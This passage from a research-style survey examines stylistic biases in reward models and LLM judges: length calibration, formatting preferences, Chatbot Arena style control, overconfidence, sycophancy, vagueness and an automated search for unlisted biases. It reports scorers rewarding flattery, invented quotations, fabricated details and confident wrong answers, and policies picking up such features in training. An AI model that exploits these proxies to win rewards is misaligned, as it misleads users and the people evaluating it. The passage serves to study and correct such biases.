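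### Indifferent overall but biased within each question

A correction can also look successful because researchers measure the wrong correlation between score and length. The pooled correlation combines the answers to all questions, while the within-prompt correlation compares only answers to the same question and then averages the results over questions.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a quick factual question and two answers to a request for repair instructions.

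| Answer | Words | Original score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question, shorter | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| Factual question, longer | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| Repair request, shorter | 200 | 3 | 3 |
| Repair request, longer | 300 | 3 | 2 |

The original model is indifferent to length within each question. But the repair answers are longer and score higher, so the pooled correlation between length and score is 0.71. The average score is 1 at 100 words, 2 at 200 and 3 at 300. Calibration subtracts these averages (the table adds 2 points back to every score to keep the overall average the same). The pooled correlation is now exactly zero, but the shorter answer wins by a point in both questions, a length bias the original model didn't have.

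This can easily happen because Bradley-Terry training fixes scores only relative to other answers to the same question. The two-point gap between the factual question and the repair request may be meaningless, but it affects the pooled correlation. When a reward model is used to choose among samples, it compares only answers to the same question, so the within-prompt correlation is the one that matters.

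Lamparth and colleagues tested whether this happens with real reward models. Using the same five models, they compared removing a length direction with applying Huang and colleagues' calibration at γ = 1. Llama 3.2 1B wrote 64 answers to each question, and they selected the one each reward model scored highest. They fitted the corrections on one set of questions and tested them on others, 512 from AlpacaEval and 807 in school mathematics. For the AlpacaEval questions, they built the length direction from the two longest and two shortest answers to each question.

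On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the mean absolute pooled correlation across the five models from 0.316 to 0.037. The table shows the within-prompt correlations and each corrected model's length-controlled win rate against its uncorrected version.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed |
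|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, the within-prompt correlation between reward and length was negative in all four recent models. Three had switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones, and the AllenAI model's existing preference for shorter answers became stronger. In three of the four, reward depended more on length after calibration than before. Removing the length direction moved the correlation towards zero in all five models.

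On the mathematics questions, all five models' scores correlated positively with length after calibration, and the four recent models' scores depended on length more than before. This would make sense if harder problems need longer solutions and the small model gets more of them wrong. Scores would then fall with length in the pooled data, and calibration would compensate by adding points for length within every problem.

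The evidence that any of this changes the quality of the chosen answers is weaker. Lamparth and colleagues count two of the calibrated models as failures because their win rates fell significantly below 50%, to 48.7% and 48.2%. But they calculated significance from the error that AlpacaEval reports, which leaves out sampling error. With 512 questions, the sampling error can be as large as 2.2 points. Most of the win rates in the table are within 2.2 points of 50%, and only DeBERTa's gain of 4.4 points reaches twice the sampling error.

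On math problems, where a program can check the chosen answer against the known result, calibration reduced the AllenAI model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9% and changed the other models' accuracy by less than a percentage point. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The four recent models averaged 69.4% both before and after.

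The recent models may have had little to gain from correction. Before it, their within-prompt correlations between length and score were between −0.06 and 0.13, compared with 0.72 on WebGPT in 2023, so length explained less than 2% of the variation in their scores.

A correlation near zero also does not guarantee better choices. Removing the length direction brought the AllenAI model closer to indifference than calibration did, but gave the lowest win rate in the test, 46.2%. One possible reason is that long answers from a 1-billion-parameter model often ramble, so a slight preference for short ones was useful. Lamparth and colleagues also point out that the length-controlled win rate shifts with answer length, so a corrected model may lose partly because it picks answers of a different length.

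*One Bias After Another* reports the same results, and the two papers share authors, so they count as one experiment. The researchers also designed one of the two methods they compared, and they didn't try other values of γ for the calibration. The finding that pooled and within-prompt correlations can move in opposite directions doesn't depend on the choice of γ, because the four-answer example shows it with arithmetic alone.

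## Which other stylistic features win comparisons at equal length?

Even a scorer that ignored length could prefer one of two equally long answers because of other surface features. For example, a writer could turn the 60-word answer about leap years into bullets, put the year in bold or open with "Certainly!" without adding information. If such a change raises the score without making the answer better, the feature is a stylistic proxy.

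The cleanest test of a stylistic feature resembles the padding test for length. Researchers add or remove the feature in an answer, leave the rest unchanged, and count how often a scorer picks the version with the feature. A scorer that ignores the feature picks that version half the time. Counting which features the winning answers have is easier but can mislead, because winning answers are usually longer and have room for more of every feature.

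### Lists, bold type and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) analyzed nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons in *From Lists to Emojis*. Of the answers that users preferred, 18.5% contained an exclamation mark, compared with 15.8% of the rejected ones. But the preferred answers were also a fifth longer, so the difference is weak evidence that exclamation marks themselves win comparisons.

The cleaner test used answers from seven open models. Removing a given feature from answers that had it produced 200 pairs per feature. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each scorer chose the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win. FsfairX and ArmoRM are reward models built on Llama 3 8B, and Skywork-Critic is a judge model of the same size. The score for Zephyr-Beta, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with DPO, is its implicit reward.

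| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 21.0 |

With 200 pairs, a result within about seven points of 50% could be due to chance. Even so, GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic clearly favored all six features. The two reward models agreed with them on little besides bold type. FsfairX chose the version with emojis only 15% of the time. So "format bias" is several biases, and the style a policy picks up will depend on which scorer its developers use.

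Zephyr-Beta learned from UltraFeedback, and the way GPT-4 labeled that dataset may explain why the model doesn't favor bold type or lists. GPT-4 scored each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and the average of those scores determined the label. Zhang and colleagues suspect that formatting influences GPT-4 less when it answers these specific questions than when it answers a general question about which answer is better.

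GPT-4's preference for formatting matters because many benchmarks use it as the judge. In examples from Zhang and colleagues, it chose answers with worse content because they were better formatted. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

Very little data can give a reward model a format bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold type or lists from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose lists 51.0% of the time and bold type 57.5%. They then mixed in pairs in which the preferred answer had the feature and the rejected answer was the same text without it. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, which is at most about 500 pairs, the reward model chose lists 77.5% of the time and bold type 88.0%. For lists, a fifth as many pairs produced a rate of 71.5%.

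The added pairs have an unusually strong effect on the reward model because formatting is the only difference within each pair, and the researchers had deleted all the pairs that might have contradicted them. The researchers also built the test pairs the same way, which probably makes the effect look larger. Still, the reward model trained on the data before any deletion chose the response with bold type 89.0% of the time and the one with a list 92.5% of the time, so ordinary preference data can produce a bias as strong as the one from the added pairs.

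The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B policies on the scores of a reward model with both biases. One round of DPO on about 60,000 questions made bold type and lists more common. When they split the questions into three rounds and had the policy write new answers before each one, it used as much formatting after the first 20,000 questions as the single round had produced, and more after that. PPO also produced more formatting than the single round of DPO. When training scores the policy's own new answers, the reward model's bias can affect the policy again each time it changes.

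Formatting can also make an answer better. A rider repairing a tyre would probably rather read numbered steps than a paragraph. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found that the scores of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, which topped the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, fit this view. On 512 varied questions, adding a list to an answer changed its score by 0.02 points on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. On 64 requests for how-to guides, a list added 2.30 points. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that lead gives the answer with the list a 91% chance of beating the same answer without it.

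The same model's reward for bold type is harder to justify, because it appeared on both sets of questions, at 0.39 and 1.04 points. Emojis lowered the score on both, by 2.20 and 1.48 points. The 2.30 points for lists could still be too many, since nobody asked readers whether the lists made the guides easier to follow.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model with a separate output for formatting, as ODIN does for length. It chose the answer with bold type 50.5% of the time and the answer with lists 53.0%. Its accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench changed by −1.1, +1.4, −0.2 and +4.6 points, so the reward model didn't need its preference for formatting to judge other qualities. But the researchers had excluded test pairs in which only one answer used bold type or lists, so the result doesn't show that formatting is worthless to readers.

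### How much does formatting sway human voters?

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry score to each one from users' votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the leaderboard's operators added features of the answers to the same regression:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \phi_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

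Here θ is a model's strength, and $f_k$ counts one feature of an answer: its tokens, headings, bold passages or list items. The coefficient $\phi_k$ measures how much having more of that feature than the competing answer helps. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token difference count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The regression estimates the effect of style separately, so θ gives each model's strength with style held constant.

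LMSYS fitted the regression with length alone, with formatting alone and with both.

| Features in the regression | Length | List items | Headings | Bold passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalization divides by the standard deviation, a model wins 56% of votes against an equally strong model when its answer is one standard deviation longer, and 51% when its answer has one standard deviation more list items. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression controls for length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers, which contain more lists.

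At equal length, formatting had little effect on human votes but a large effect on GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues removed a feature completely from one of two otherwise identical answers, while the regression averages over real answers that differ in many ways at once. Some voters may also like lists while others dislike them, which the average would hide.

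Holding style constant changed the leaderboard. Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Many models share a rank, so a small change in score can move a model several places. LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in its table the model stays 6th overall and rises only from 4th to 3rd on hard questions.

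Style was only part of the reason for GPT-4o mini's high rank. Interconnects' *GPT-4o mini changed ChatBotArena*, a commentary based on reading some of the published comparisons, describes the model's distinctive use of lists and line breaks but also notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused too many requests. Refusals are short and usually lose, so a regression with a length term may attribute part of such a loss to length and raise the score of a model that refuses too often.

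LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational, so the estimated effects of style may include the effects of better content. AlpacaEval's length adjustment has the same limitation. For example, step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

### Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to the Arena, and it took second place. Meta's announcement described this version as optimized for conversation. Meta released a different version to the public, which later entered the leaderboard in 32nd place.

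The operators published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. Its answers were long and chatty, with many emojis. The operators said their early analysis showed that style and tone were an important factor in its results, and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference.

The case shows that one developer could move a model about thirty places without releasing a better one. We can't tell which feature was responsible, because the two versions differed in length, tone and formatting. Zhang and colleagues had found that GPT-4 favored responses with emojis but human voters in the earlier Arena data didn't, so the emojis may have mattered less than the length and the friendly tone.

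The operators, by then called LMArena, also extended their regression to tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which observes that recent models seem more emotionally expressive than their predecessors. It adds the number of emojis and a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. A warm tone can be part of a good answer, for instance to someone who has just lost a job. LMArena notes that positive answers may also tend to be better ones, and a regression on votes cannot rule this out.

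### Confident answers

Human raters seem to trust confident answers too much. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness, and asked raters to mark the errors. Raters noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive answers. So raters who want accurate answers can still reward confidence, because it makes mistakes harder to notice.

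In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

*One Bias After Another* also tested its five reward models for this, using questions with known correct answers. The researchers wrote each answer in two forms, one direct and one beginning with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The hedge adds only seven words, so length can't account for much of the difference.

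Confidence makes a correct answer better because readers can act on it more easily, but a wrong answer is better hedged, since the hedge warns readers to check it. A sound reward model should therefore score direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers.

All five reward models significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, the reverse of the correct order. They also chose the correct answer 22.6% less often on average when it was the hedged one. A policy trained on such scores gets higher rewards for sounding sure, whether or not it is right. Lamparth and colleagues found a policy that became more confident once its training penalized length.

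The researchers then took the reward models' hidden states and removed the direction that separates hedged from direct answers, as they had done for verbosity. Afterward, each model tended to favor the direct version on questions where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and the hedged version where it had ranked them wrongly. So the reward models did carry some information about when confidence was warranted, but a general preference for directness had masked it.

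### Agreement, jargon and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examines five features: length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them whatever the facts). The researchers edited answers to strengthen one feature at a time and had preference models compare the edited and original versions. The models chose the edited version more than 60% of the time.

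In existing preference data, the five features, which include length, had a slightly negative average correlation with human choices (−0.12) and a clearly positive one with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36). Because these are averages, they don't show how large the gap is for jargon or vagueness alone.

Agreeing with the user makes an answer better only when the user is right. A good answer agrees with a user who says that 1900 was not a leap year and politely disagrees with one who says that it was. A scorer that hasn't learned the rule for century years can't tell deserved agreement from flattery by the surface wording. This may be why *One Bias After Another* found sycophancy in all the reward models it tested but couldn't correct it well by removing a single direction.

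Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) warn in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that reward models trained on large, noisy datasets can learn sycophancy. Wang and colleagues measured a mild form of sycophancy using invented messages from users who believe in conspiracy theories. They had language models edit answers to tell the user that staying vigilant shows responsible skepticism. Skywork's reward model scored the edited answers 0.24 to 1.05 points higher, depending on which language model did the editing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they used as a judge, chose the edited answers only 9% to 36% of the time.

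Jargon is useful to some readers, and the evidence that reward models favor it for its own sake is weaker than the evidence that they favor formatting. When Wang and colleagues' editors added terms from cognitive psychology to answers about whether the model is conscious, the score rose by 2.22 points with one editor but by only 0.42 and 0.24 with the other two, and the overall effect wasn't significant. Short technical explanations in parentheses had a clearer effect, raising the score by about 1.5 to 2.2 points, though the judge chose the edited answers at most 39% of the time.

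*RewardExplainer* (2026) lists "polished or prestigious language" among six features that another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, may wrongly reward. The list comes from only 50 pairs of answers, so it is more a suggestion of what to test than a measurement.

Of these features, vagueness is the hardest to justify as part of quality. A hedged answer still makes a definite statement and indicates how sure readers should be of it, whereas a vague one, such as "leap years depend on several astronomical factors", gives them nothing definite to check. This may be why vague answers can win, since a scorer looking for mistakes won't find any.

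### Searching for preferences nobody listed

Most of the tests so far start from features that researchers already suspected. Wang and colleagues instead got their results on vigilance, psychology terms and explanations in parentheses from an automated search for unknown biases in Skywork's reward model. The search needs only the model's scores. They called a feature a bias if adding it to an answer raised the reward model's average score but the judge chose the version with the feature less than half the time.

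The search began with questions on 20 topics. A language model looked at sampled answers and their scores and proposed features that the high-scoring answers shared. Other language models then edited answers to include each feature, with instructions to change as little as possible and keep the length about the same. The search kept the features with the strongest effects, generated variations on them and repeated the process. Finally, the researchers tested the remaining features with three different editors and removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind.

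This left 17 candidates from 7 of the topics. On questions the search hadn't used, the reward model significantly favored 10 of the 17 while the judge significantly disliked them. The 17 had survived a search through hundreds of proposals per topic, so 10 of 17 is the share that held up on new questions, not the reward model's error rate across features in general.

The table gives five of the ten. The ranges cover the three editors.

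| Feature added to the answer | Questions about | Change in score | Judge chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Opening claim to be objective and unbiased | Political opinions | +1.16 to +1.33 | 36–41% |
| Uncited quotation from a named official | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| Claim to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
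| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |

The researchers tested fabrication directly because of the invented quotations. Adding plausible but false details about an event that never happened raised the score by 2.52 points, and the judge chose these answers 16% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that such scores may help explain an earlier finding that RLHF can make answers more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

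Some of these results are less clear than the triple-space result. Several of the edited answers were one-line refusals. Adding a sentence about professional help to "I can't help with that" more than triples its length, whatever the instructions said, so part of the 2.46 to 3.20 points could be length bias. The advice could also be kind, although both the judge and the researchers' manual check counted it as undesirable.

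Triple spaces can't legitimately improve an answer, but they may still make it longer in tokens, because a language model usually reads the extra spaces as additional tokens even though they add no words. A simple preference for more tokens can't explain their effect on the reward model's score, though, because triple spaces raised it by 2.37 points for questions about conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.68 for workplace emails.

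Wang and colleagues tested one family of reward models on questions that a language model had written, so other reward models may have quite different quirks. They also caution that a policy may never learn some of these features, because it rarely or never writes them. For example, none of the sampled answers about politics had triple spaces, so ordinary training would have had nothing to reinforce. But a third of the unedited answers to the messages about conspiracy theories praised the user's vigilance.
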